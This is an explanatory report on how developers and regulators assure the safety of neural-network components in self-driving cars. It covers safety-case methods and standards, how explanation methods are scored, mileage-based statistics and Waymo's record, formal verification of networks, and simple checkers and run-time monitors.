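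According to Lee and colleagues, the safety case for a classical system largely stabilises once its designers have validated it. Developers of AI systems discover many capabilities and failures only after training, so they have to revise the case as they learn more. Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence, including test results, formal methods, expert judgement, operational data and evidence about a model's internal mechanism. A developer can therefore use explanation in a safety case, but can also build one mostly from other evidence.

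### From a hazard to a test of the network

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, the developer collects evidence and fills in a ready-made argument pattern. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to an emergency braking system designed to avoid hitting pedestrians, and lists 34 items of evidence.

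The developer starts with the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle and works out what the learned component must do to control each risk. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. The developer then translates this into measurable requirements for the network, such as a position error of at most 5 pixels and an accuracy of at least 0.93 in detecting whether a person is present. Under the robustness requirements, the detector must also work throughout a stated range of lighting and whatever the person's pose.

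The developer must also justify the translation. The car at the crossing, travelling at 14 m/s, needs 21 metres to stop. A detector that works from 50 metres therefore has 29 metres, or about two seconds, to find the pedestrian. At ten frames per second, that is about 20 frames. If the detector missed the pedestrian in 7% of frames and the misses were independent, it would almost never miss 20 times in a row. But low sun lasts longer than two seconds and could make the detector miss the pedestrian in all 20 frames. The figure of 0.93 therefore supports the claim only if the developer also has evidence about misses that persist across frames.

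Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what the written requirements capture. Vidot and colleagues found the same difficulty with runways. AMLAS also assumes that the requirements passed down to the component are the right ones, which the safety case for the whole vehicle has to establish. That wider case may also leave the developer with less to prove about the camera network, for example if a radar with conventional software also detects obstacles.

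Under AMLAS, the developer must always set requirements for performance and robustness. Interpretability is a "soft constraint" that may be crucial to whether people accept the component, but it counts as a safety requirement only if the developer links it clearly to a safety outcome. For example, the developer could require that engineers be able to find out from a recorded frame why the pedestrian detector missed a person, if the company shows how it would use the answer to prevent another miss.Keeping passengers reassured would not qualify as a safety outcome. The argument pattern has a branch for interpretability, but the developer has to fill it in.

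### What the other standards require

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The developer rates each hazardous event by how severe it could be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could control it. The rating determines how rigorous the development must be. For the pedestrian detector, the standard applies to problems such as a memory fault that corrupts the weights. The 2018 edition does not specifically require the developer to explain a neural network.

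If the network misses a pedestrian in low sun while the hardware and code work perfectly, nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448 (2022), on the safety of the intended functionality, covers this case. Under the standard, the low sun is a triggering condition and the network's weakness in low sun is a functional insufficiency. The developer has to search for triggering conditions, trace them to insufficiencies, and reduce the risk from both known and unknown dangerous scenarios. The standard does not prescribe an explanation method for this, but a developer who doesn't know why the network failed in low sun will find it hard to tell whether wet roads or oncoming headlights could trigger the same failure.

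ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both standards to AI. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it concentrates on machine learning but does not cover specific methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. Priyadershi and colleagues report that an annex treats explainability as a safety-related property. The main text describes a chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or insufficiency, which leads to an AI error that can spread through the system. The developer must identify the errors, faults and insufficiencies in such chains through a safety analysis, examine whether the training data are complete and representative, and monitor the system in service. Of these documents, ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to requiring an explanation of the learned component.

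UL 4600 applies to the whole vehicle, including its learned components. Omeiza and Kunze, in *Explainability*, describe it as a safety-case approach to autonomous products, particularly self-driving cars. It leaves the choice of technology and evidence largely to the developer. The developer could therefore include a heat map as evidence, but would have to argue for its value, as for any other item.

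### Who has to accept the case

In the United States, no federal agency approves a car before sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and it does not have to explain its network to anyone before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order a recall afterwards. States set their own conditions for driverless cars on their roads. Many of the federal standards assume a human driver, and NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes research into how 81 of them apply to new designs, particularly those with automated driving systems. The trend in the first half of 2026 was towards lighter regulation. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that NHTSA asked in January which of its standards no longer served a meaningful safety purpose.

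In the European Union, a national authority must approve each vehicle type. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles date from 2022, and the legislation tracker Europalov lists a limit of 1,500 registrations per type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules with effect from 24 March. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) explains that manufacturers can now produce systems for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, in large series. The limit apparently still applies to robotaxis.

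The United Kingdom is replacing its old rules in stages under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government will authorise self-driving vehicles that meet safety principles based on careful and competent human drivers, and a company will take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. In June 2025 the government said it planned to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027. The National Physical Laboratory had earlier recommended that automated decisions "must be explainable" after an incident. Omeiza and Kunze, who quote this advice from a Law Commission consultation paper, criticised the paper for not giving fuller guidance on what this would require.

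On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their virtual test tools are credible and that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, monitor its performance after sale, and install a data recorder. The driving system must also perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

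The forum adopted a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types in advance, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185, and a Global Technical Regulation, which countries with other systems, such as the United States, can write into their own law. NHTSA asked for public comment on the draft in early 2026, partly to decide how it might relate to any future US action. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. The later date is probably right for the UN Regulation, because new UN Regulations normally take at least six months to enter into force.

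The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records a co-chair of the drafting group explaining that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This gives the assessor a lot of discretion. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance, due for discussion in September, meant to make authorities interpret the requirements similarly. One proposed amendment would add that the examples in the guidance are not compulsory and that authorities should assess each safety case on its own merits. Two authorities could therefore still disagree about how much explanation to require for the same car.

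### Making interpretability a claim

A company that wants explanation to count in its safety case can include a claim about it. Rhys Ward and Ibrahim Habli published a pattern for arguing such a claim in 2020, which *Ethical Assurance* (2021) summarises. The top claim is that a particular model is "sufficiently interpretable" in a given context. The developer first has to ask why the project needs interpretability and set requirements accordingly. Ward says in *Interpretability requirements* that one project may have to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons, while another may be unable to tolerate any accident and so need to predict the model's behaviour in advance.

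The argument then has to show that the explanation method and its format suit the purpose, the people who will use them and the time available. The pattern could look like this for the pedestrian detector:

| Part of the case | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector is interpretable enough for the company's engineers to find out why it missed a pedestrian |
| Context | Engineers have the recorded frames, the exact version of the network and two weeks |
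| Argument | Editing one feature of a frame at a time and running the network again shows which features changed its output, and the engineers can do this in the time available |
| Evidence | In a trial with 50 planted causes, engineers who did not know the answers identified 46 within two weeks |

The pattern is useful because an assessor can challenge each part separately. In this example, an assessor might accept the trial but object that all 50 causes were visible objects, while real misses may come from combinations of glare, distance and clothing. The pattern does not set how many correct answers are enough, so the developer still has to justify accepting 46 out of 50 by considering what would happen after the other four.

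### A pattern for a car that takes instructions

Passengers may be able to tell a car driven by a vision-language-action model what to do, which creates a hazard that older safety cases did not cover. A passenger might ask the car to reverse while a child is standing behind it. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for SimLingo, a research model that uses a camera to drive in the CARLA simulator and can respond to written instructions.

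They began with the kind of hazard analysis used for ISO 26262. They listed nine driving situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, and worked out what a dangerous instruction could lead to in each. They also analysed safe instructions, which hazard analysis normally ignores, because a car that refused every instruction would avoid the dangerous ones but might not reach its destination.

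The top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use, and one claim under it is that the model can reject dangerous instructions. The developer divides this second claim by driving situation, so one of the resulting claims might be that the model rejects dangerous instructions at an intersection. The developer keeps dividing until each claim is narrow enough to support with evidence from the system's documents and outputs. For the intersection, the evidence might be a set of simulator runs in which someone tells the car to turn across oncoming traffic and the car waits.

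This method organises the work well, but the safety case can't be more complete than the list of situations. For example, an instruction to overtake may be safe on a straight road but dangerous near a hidden crossing, and both fall under "overtaking". The top claim also applies only to the simulator, so using the case for a real street would need a further argument.

Explanation plays a small part in this safety case. Yu and colleagues derived their main claims from a set of functions that includes SimLingo's ability to comment on the driving situation, but they leave patterns for explainability to future work. A comment such as "I am waiting for the oncoming car" would be weak evidence that the model had rejected an instruction for that reason. Manalu and colleagues found that changing the meaning of the text often had little effect on the trajectory in the driving models they tested.

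### Which explanation can meet which demand

Developers often choose an explanation method because it is popular or easy to run. Priyadershi and colleagues started from the other end, by asking what kind of evidence the standards require and which methods could produce it. From AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 they derived 19 criteria, which they spread over seven stages of a system's life. The four criteria for hazard identification are easiest to follow with the low sun at the crossing:

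| Criterion | What would meet it |
|---|---|
| A directed cause-and-effect chain | Low sun causes the detector to miss the pedestrian, which causes the car to drive on |
| A quantified effect size | Glare shortens the distance at which the car first reacts by 15 metres |
| Control of confounding | The 15 metres exclude the effect of parked vehicles, which hide more pedestrians when the sun is low |
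| A list of triggering conditions | Low sun, fog, a dirty lens and so on |

They then scored six classes of method against every criterion: structural causal models, causal tracing (which follows an effect from one variable to the next), SHAP, Grad-CAM, counterfactual explanations and reasoning traces. A method gets 2 points if its type of output satisfies the criterion, 1 if it partly satisfies it and 0 if it cannot. The quality of a particular explanation doesn't affect the score.

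| Method | Satisfies | Partially satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reasoning trace | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

For each stage, they subtracted the best non-causal score from the best causal score and divided by the maximum possible. Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum is 8. The structural causal model scored 8, and the best non-causal method, the counterfactual explanation, scored 3. The gap is therefore

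(8 − 3) / 8 = 62.5%

Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods necessary at a stage if the gap is at least 30%, and three stages meet this threshold. They report all the figures in the table below except the one for model development, which is calculated from their scores.

| Stage | Number of criteria | Gap in favour of causal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 | 62.5% |
| Safety requirements | 2 | 0 |
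| Data management | 3 | 50% |
| Model development | 1 | −50% |
| Model verification | 2 | 0 |
| Run-time monitoring | 3 | 0 |
| Incident investigation | 4 | 50% |

A developer can use this table to avoid wasted work. Priyadershi and colleagues find SHAP admissible for safety requirements and verification, and Grad-CAM for verification only. For run-time monitoring, reasoning traces and structural causal models each score 4 out of 6, so neither fully meets the criteria. At the model development stage, reasoning traces rank above both causal methods.

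### Why a ranking cannot serve as a chain

SHAP produces a list of features in order of importance. To see what such a list leaves out, suppose that a learned planner receives the camera image and the pedestrian detector's result, and that its score for driving on is

0.1 + 0.4G + 0.4M

where G is 1 if there is glare in the image and M is 1 if the detector missed the pedestrian. In a frame with both, the score is 0.9. Compared with a clear frame in which the detector works, the Shapley values are 0.4 for the glare and 0.4 for the miss.

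If the glare caused the miss, removing the glare would lower the score by 0.8, because the detector would also find the pedestrian. If dirt on the detector's lens caused the miss, removing the glare would lower the score by only 0.4. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, but a sunshade would solve the whole problem in the first case and only half of it in the second.

An engineer needs to know whether the glare caused the detector's miss, and a ranked list does not show causation. Calculating the values more precisely would not change that. The engineer could find this out in another way, for example by shining a lamp into the detector's camera on a test track, but the evidence would then come from that test rather than from the ranking.

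### How much weight the scores can bear

Priyadershi and colleagues scored the methods themselves. They plan to have outside experts repeat the scoring, but have not yet done so, and say they will downgrade any verdict the experts contest. They found that all three verdicts hold if any single score changes by one step. However, if the best non-causal method gained one point on each of two criteria, the gap would fall to 25% for incident investigation and about 17% for data management, both below the threshold, which would overturn those verdicts. The gap for hazard identification would still be 37.5%.

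Such changes are plausible, since the scores depend on how one reads the standards. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that two of the three data-management criteria are their own formalisations of the clauses. They also define "causal" strictly, as Pearl's two higher levels, and accept that other readings would favour causal methods less. Safety engineers often use "cause-and-effect chain" more loosely, to mean a well-reasoned account that people assemble from tests, expertise and past failures. Under that reading, a developer could satisfy ISO/PAS 8800 with a chain that engineers drew by hand and checked link by link, without any automated explanation method. The scores are therefore better evidence of what each method can supply by itself than of which methods a developer needs.

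All four researchers work for NVIDIA, which sells technology to carmakers, and this is a reason for outsiders to repeat the scoring. However, the results don't obviously favour the company, since the reasoning traces from its Alpamayo models fully satisfied only three criteria.

The most important limit for an assessor is that an admissible method can still give a wrong answer. A structural causal model with a false arrow from the hedge to the sun would still get full marks for containing a directed chain. The model the researchers fitted in their pilot missed several effects that a simple comparison of clips revealed. They conclude that a correlational method can be a useful screen where the causal model is weak, as long as nobody presents its results as causal evidence. The developer of the pedestrian detector could use SHAP to identify glare as a possible cause, then support the causal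 claim with track tests in which only the glare changes.

### What certification experts expected

Before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in AI, explanation methods and certification for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024). The experts thought explanation methods could help developers by revealing biases and failures in a model, but they were divided over whether certification should use them. Fresz and colleagues expected the effect on certification to be limited, because certifiers need complete and correct information about a system, which explanation methods may not provide.

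It is reasonable to treat heat maps differently in development and certification. A developer who sees a heat map highlight a hedge can remove the hedge from the image to test whether the network relies on it, and loses an hour if the map was wrong. A certifier who accepts a wrong map as proof that the network responds to pedestrians may approve a dangerous car. A certifier could still use explanations to look for defects, since one confirmed defect is informative even if the method misses many others.

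Fifteen interviews are too few to establish what certifiers in general believe, and they took place before many of the tests of driving models described above. In a later summary of this and another study, Fresz concluded that certification of AI would rest mainly on analysing its development process, with explanation methods and formal verification in a supporting role. The UN rules are partly consistent with this, since they require an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system, but they also require evidence of how the finished vehicle performs in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads.

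## Assessing a system by testing, proof and design instead of explanation

Regulators approve medicines based on clinical trials, even when nobody fully understands how the medicines work. An assessor could likewise judge a driverless car by its record, and if that record is good enough, it may not matter why the car's network brakes. Where nobody can collect a long enough record, a mathematical proof might show that the network never produces a dangerous output, or engineers could add a simple device that stops dangerous outputs from reaching the wheels. These methods don't require the assessor to trust explanations such as heat maps or reasoning traces.

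### How many miles a clean record needs

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death, and deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of such a record:

P(no deaths) = e^(−λn)

If λ were high, a clean record would be unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the value of λ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

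According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), human drivers in the United States have had about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014. An autonomous fleet would need to drive about 272 million miles without a death to bring the upper confidence limit on its fatal crash rate down to 1.1. With one death, it would need about 431 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the RAND Corporation did a similar calculation with a rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles.

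Reaching that distance shows only that the fleet is probably no worse than human drivers. If its true death rate were 20% lower than theirs, it would need to drive a little over 6 billion miles, with about 55 deaths, to have an even chance of proving that it is any better.

Kalra and Paddock's RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, concluded that test fleets would take tens or even hundreds of years to drive far enough to show that the cars are safe. Fleets have since grown faster than that suggests, but they grew by carrying passengers, so the conclusion still holds for an assessor who has to decide before the cars go into service.

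For aircraft, the same formula requires 3 billion flight hours to show a rate of one failure per billion hours. A thousand aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would take about 820 years to fly that many hours.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) discuss how confidence gained before testing can close this gap. Suppose an assessor starts by treating every possible failure rate for a system as equally likely. After n hours without a failure, the chance of another n failure-free hours is only about 50%. If earlier analysis had made the assessor 90% confident that the system contained no dangerous fault, the chance would be at least 97%. A fleet can then start small and grow, as each period without failures supports confidence in a longer one.

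For conventional software, the initial 90% comes from traceability, structural coverage and review, but these establish little about a neural network that processes camera images. Testing therefore replaces explanation fairly well at the failure rates people accept on roads, but not at those they require for critical aircraft functions.

### What Waymo's record shows

The robotaxi company Waymo has the longest driverless record with published mileage. Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Some of the counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

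| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Crash in which any airbag deployed | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury crash between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear injury crash between vehicles | 88 | 169 | −48% |

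The human figures come from police crash reports and mileage data for the same counties, and cover only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ between parts of a city. For the human figures, it also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look worse than it is.

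Many minor crashes by human drivers are never reported to police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the benchmark to match. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and the benchmark includes drunk and drowsy drivers. It shows that Waymo's cars do better than current traffic, which is a lower standard than the careful and competent driver in British law. The record also reflects the whole service, including remote staff who can help the cars, so it doesn't measure the neural networks alone.

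The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

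IIHS criticized the federal data more than it criticized Waymo. Companies must report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors do not. The researchers also had to judge which reported incidents a reasonable person would have taken to the police, and they kept 22% of the 736. The institute's president said the data system was not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all reporting companies, so it does not need mileage. It can show that intersection crashes make up a smaller share of the total, but not that crashes are rarer.

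Waymo's cars also had 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims over 25.3 million miles than the general driving population, and 90% fewer than recent cars with modern driver assistance, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The advantage is therefore not mainly due to old cars in the benchmark. The insurer Swiss Re produced these figures with Waymo, so they are less independent than the IIHS figures.

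Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets. They do not establish whether the same is true of fatal crashes. Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles, close to the 272 million derived above, but that figure assumes no deaths. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on them. The upper limit on its fatal crash rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of its three most serious crashes was fatal, and about 2.9 if all three were.

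The large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely if the ratio of deaths to serious injuries is similar for human and automated drivers. The ratio may differ, because a network that rarely errs but fails to brake at all when it does could have few serious crashes, with a high share of them fatal.

### Why an update or a new city weakens the evidence

The formula assumes a constant rate, but Waymo's record combines many software releases. Waymo pools them because dividing the miles would leave too few for each release, and it assesses new releases separately through its safety case.

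Waymo's published total rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to 271.3 million six months later, or about 3.9 million miles a week. A release that stays in service for six weeks would therefore cover about 23 million miles. At Waymo's average rate, it would have about 16 injury crashes over that distance, compared with about 87 for human drivers, so a serious deterioration would soon be visible. But even six weeks without a death would only lower the upper limit on the death rate to 13 per 100 million miles, about twelve times the human rate.

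An assessor can give a new release some credit for its predecessor's record, but it is hard to say how much. When an engineer edits a conventional program, traceability shows which functions the edit can affect. Retraining a network can change every weight, so more training on wet roads might also change how it responds to low sun.

A new city raises a similar difficulty. Waymo's present cities have hardly any snow, so its record contains almost no information about driving in it. Insurers often handle partly relevant records with credibility weighting, which averages a client's own record with a general benchmark. Suppose an insurer gives Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles a weight of 40%, and a human benchmark of 3.77 a weight of 60%. The estimate for the new city is then

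0.4 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 3.77 ≈ 2.5

With an 80% weight on Waymo's record, it would be 1.3. The insurer can correct the weight as claims arrive, but the assessor has to choose one before the first car drives there.

An average can also conceal a fault in one situation, as it did when Waymo's cars failed to stop for school buses.

### What a proof about a network covers

Formal verification can cover every input in a stated range, including those that nobody would think to test. The developer specifies a range of inputs and a property that the outputs must have. A program then tries to find a counterexample, which is an input in the range whose output violates the property, or to prove that none exists.

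Suppose, for example, that a network has one input x between 0 and 2, two neurons a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 1), and the output y = a − b. The developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. Since a is at most 2 and b is at least 0, bounding each neuron separately shows only that y is at most 2. The verification program therefore splits the range at x = 1, where b starts to rise above zero. When x is between 0 and 1, b is zero and a is at most 1, so y is at most 1. When x is between 1 and 2, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The two cases cover all the inputs, so y never exceeds 1.

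Each additional neuron can double the number of cases a proof must cover. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Their program splits a neuron into separate cases only when it cannot reach an answer otherwise. After it had split about 10% of the neurons, the rest often needed no splitting.

Researchers tested the method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. The version they tested uses 45 small neural networks instead, which fit into 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The output is one of five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Developers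 had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out errors between the tested points.

Katz and colleagues proved, for all 42 networks they checked, that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. One such property took just under eight hours of computing in total. Other properties turned out differently:

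- One network gave advice that it should not have given when the vertical separation was large. The counterexample confirmed a fault already seen in simulation, which the developers planned to remove by retraining.
- Another property failed on 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and the property had not allowed for that.
- Some checks ran out of time.

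They did not prove that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision, which would also require modelling how both aircraft move. They also used rounded arithmetic for speed, and noted that their results were therefore not fully guaranteed.

The programs have improved much since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools and a wide range of test problems. The ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, are now among the smaller ones. The largest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of the questions about it concern changes to a single pixel. Transformers are harder to verify, especially large ones, so one competing team proposed a set of problems using transformers with only two or three layers. These classify photographs of 32 by 32 pixels with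 about 60% accuracy. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super driving model, at 34 billion parameters, is almost 250 times the size of the largest network in the competition.

### From small changes to "stops for pedestrians"

For image networks, developers usually prove local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image x if it gives the same answer for every image x′ that satisfies

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ

This means that no pixel value differs by more than δ. In the competition's transformer problems, δ is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale.

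Such a proof rules out failures caused by faint noise around one photograph. But if the network misses the pedestrian in that photograph, the proof shows only that it also misses the pedestrian in all the nearby images. The region it covers is also very small. When a person in a dark coat moves slightly in front of a white wall, the pixels at the edge of the coat can change by 100 steps or more.

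To prove that a car stops for pedestrians, a developer would have to define which images show a pedestrian in the car's path. Nobody can write that definition, as Vidot and colleagues found with runways. A complete definition would be a perfect pedestrian detector that could replace the network. Faster verification programs won't solve this problem. ACAS Xu avoids it because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can state "another aircraft directly ahead" in numbers.

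One set of problems described by Ladner and colleagues narrows the gap by testing a property of a vehicle on a road instead of pixel values. A generative network takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verification program treats the two as one network and checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance throughout a small range of inputs. However, the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, at 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. If the generator never produces low sun behind a hedge, the proof does not apply to the crossing where the car missed the pedestrian.

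Formal verification works best as a substitute for explanation when a network is small and its inputs are meaningful. In a car, that might include a network that uses a list of detected objects to choose a speed, but not the network that detects those objects.

### A simple checker around a complex controller

Engineers can also accept that the network will sometimes be wrong, and limit the harm it can do. In the Simplex pattern, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller normally runs the system. A checker switches to a simple backup controller before the system reaches a state from which the backup could not recover. Engineers have to verify the checker and the backup, but not the complex controller. Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance, and the standard ASTM F3269 describes it.

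For the car travelling at 14 m/s, the backup could be full braking. The car needs 21 metres to stop, including a half-second delay. If the checker runs ten times a second, it must allow for the worst case until its next run, such as the network accelerating the car at 3 m/s². The car would then travel 1.4 metres and reach 14.3 m/s, from which it needs 21.8 metres to stop. The checker must therefore brake when the nearest obstacle is 23.2 metres away, or 24.2 metres if the distance measurement can be wrong by a metre. This rule takes a few lines of code and holds for any network.

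A checker can also make testing feasible. Suppose an assessor wants at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this directly would take 30 million hours of testing without a dangerous failure. The system also meets the target if the network issues a dangerous command at most once in 10,000 hours and the checker misses at most one in 1,000 of those commands. By the same rule, the network must run for 30,000 hours without issuing a dangerous command, and the checker must catch all of 3,000 dangerous commands.

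This calculation assumes that the network and the checker fail independently, but low sun could blind the cameras of both. If most of the network's errors occur in low sun, and the checker then misses one in 10 of them, the combined rate is about one failure in 100,000 hours, a hundred times the target rate.

Bloomfield and Rushby make the general argument for relying on such designs. In what they call the dependability perspective, engineers need a nearly complete understanding of any component that safety depends on. They consider this infeasible for learned components, so they argue that safety should depend on these as little as possible and that conventional components should guard them, with several layers of defence. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they criticise the shift of attention from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

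They distinguish guards that engineers have assured to a high standard from guards without such assurance. An unassured guard may still prevent accidents, but an assessor can't assign it a figure such as one miss in 1,000. A geofence, which keeps a drone inside a permitted area, is a good candidate for an assured guard. It compares the drone's position with a boundary, so it needs a reliable position measurement and some geometry, but no camera.

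### The checker also has to perceive the world

The braking rule is simple only because it takes the distance to the nearest obstacle as given. Some part of the system has to measure that distance and decide what counts as an obstacle. Radar and laser scanners can measure distance without a neural network, but a checker that braked for every reflection would stop the car for plastic bags and steam, and other drivers might run into it. To ignore harmless objects, the checker has to recognise them, which usually requires a learned component.

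Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that every system that interacts with the world needs a model of its surroundings. In autonomous vehicles, a learned perception system builds that model, and they hold that nobody can assure the model's accuracy. If the model is wrong, a verified checker that relies on it will work as specified but still make the wrong decision.

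They propose different kinds of sensors and networks, several layers of defence, explanations, and very narrow operating conditions that developers can assess one at a time. They therefore want to rely on learned perception as little as possible, but do not claim that a street vehicle can do without it. An end-to-end model makes the problem harder because it need not produce a list of objects that a checker could use, so the checker needs its own perception system.

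Some safety rules depend less than others on recognising objects. At the crossing, the pedestrian stepped out from behind a hedge 15 metres ahead. A rule to brake for pedestrians at 24 metres would not have helped, because the hedge still hid the pedestrian at that distance. A checker could instead require the car to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see to be clear. With 15 metres clear, the maximum speed is 11.4 m/s, or about 41 km/h. A laser scanner can measure clear space without classifying the hedge. But the car would have to slow down for every hedge and parked van, even those with nobody behind them.

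The backup also needs a safe state. A car can usually brake to a halt, although stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous. But an aircraft has to keep flying. Developers also use learned alarms that estimate when a network is likely to be wrong, but these alarms would need assurance too.

Bloomfield and Rushby's approach can remove most of the need to explain the network in a drone confined to a fenced area or a robot in a cage. For a car on a city street, it limits that need to fewer components, mainly those that identify what is in the car's path.

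### Questions that still need an explanation

What the network relies on determines how much of its safety record carries over to a new release or a new city. If it recognises crossings by a style of road marking used only in its present cities, the assessor should give the old record little weight. The assessor can't discover this reliance from mileage alone until the cars have driven in the new city.

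Explanations can also help engineers and assessors decide what to test, prove or guard against. For example, a track test or a proof covers low sun only if someone chooses to include it. If a checker guards the network, the assessor needs to know whether the two share a weakness. An engineer could find possible shared weaknesses by editing recorded frames, then measure on a track how often the network and the checker fail together.

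After a failure, engineers have to decide what to change. A verification program may find one input on which the network fails, and the checker's log may contain hundreds. Engineers still have to work out what those inputs have in common before they can tell whether retraining has removed the fault or only corrected the recorded examples.

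## Predicting failure while the system runs

A run-time monitor checks a system in operation and raises an alarm when a failure seems near. A simple example is a rule that brakes when the nearest obstacle is closer than the stopping distance, a threshold engineers can calculate. Most monitors for learned components instead compute a score, such as how unfamiliar the current camera image is. Developers cannot calculate the alarm threshold for such a score and have to estimate it from recorded drives.

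### Building a monitor

Suppose a company wants a monitor for the car that drove on towards the pedestrian in low sun. Its engineers would go through these steps:

1. They define the failure precisely enough to label it in recordings. It might be a planned trajectory that passes within a metre of a person in the next three seconds. They also need the moment at which each failure begins, or they can't tell how early an alarm came. For *FailureSpot* (2026), a monitor for robot arms, researchers went through recordings frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly deviated from its task.
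2. They choose a signal that might change before a failure.
3. They set the alarm threshold on drives that they did not use to train the monitor.
4. They fix the response, such as slowing down, braking fully or asking a person to take over.
5. They run the finished monitor on further drives and measure how many failures it detects, how early, and how often it raises a false alarm.

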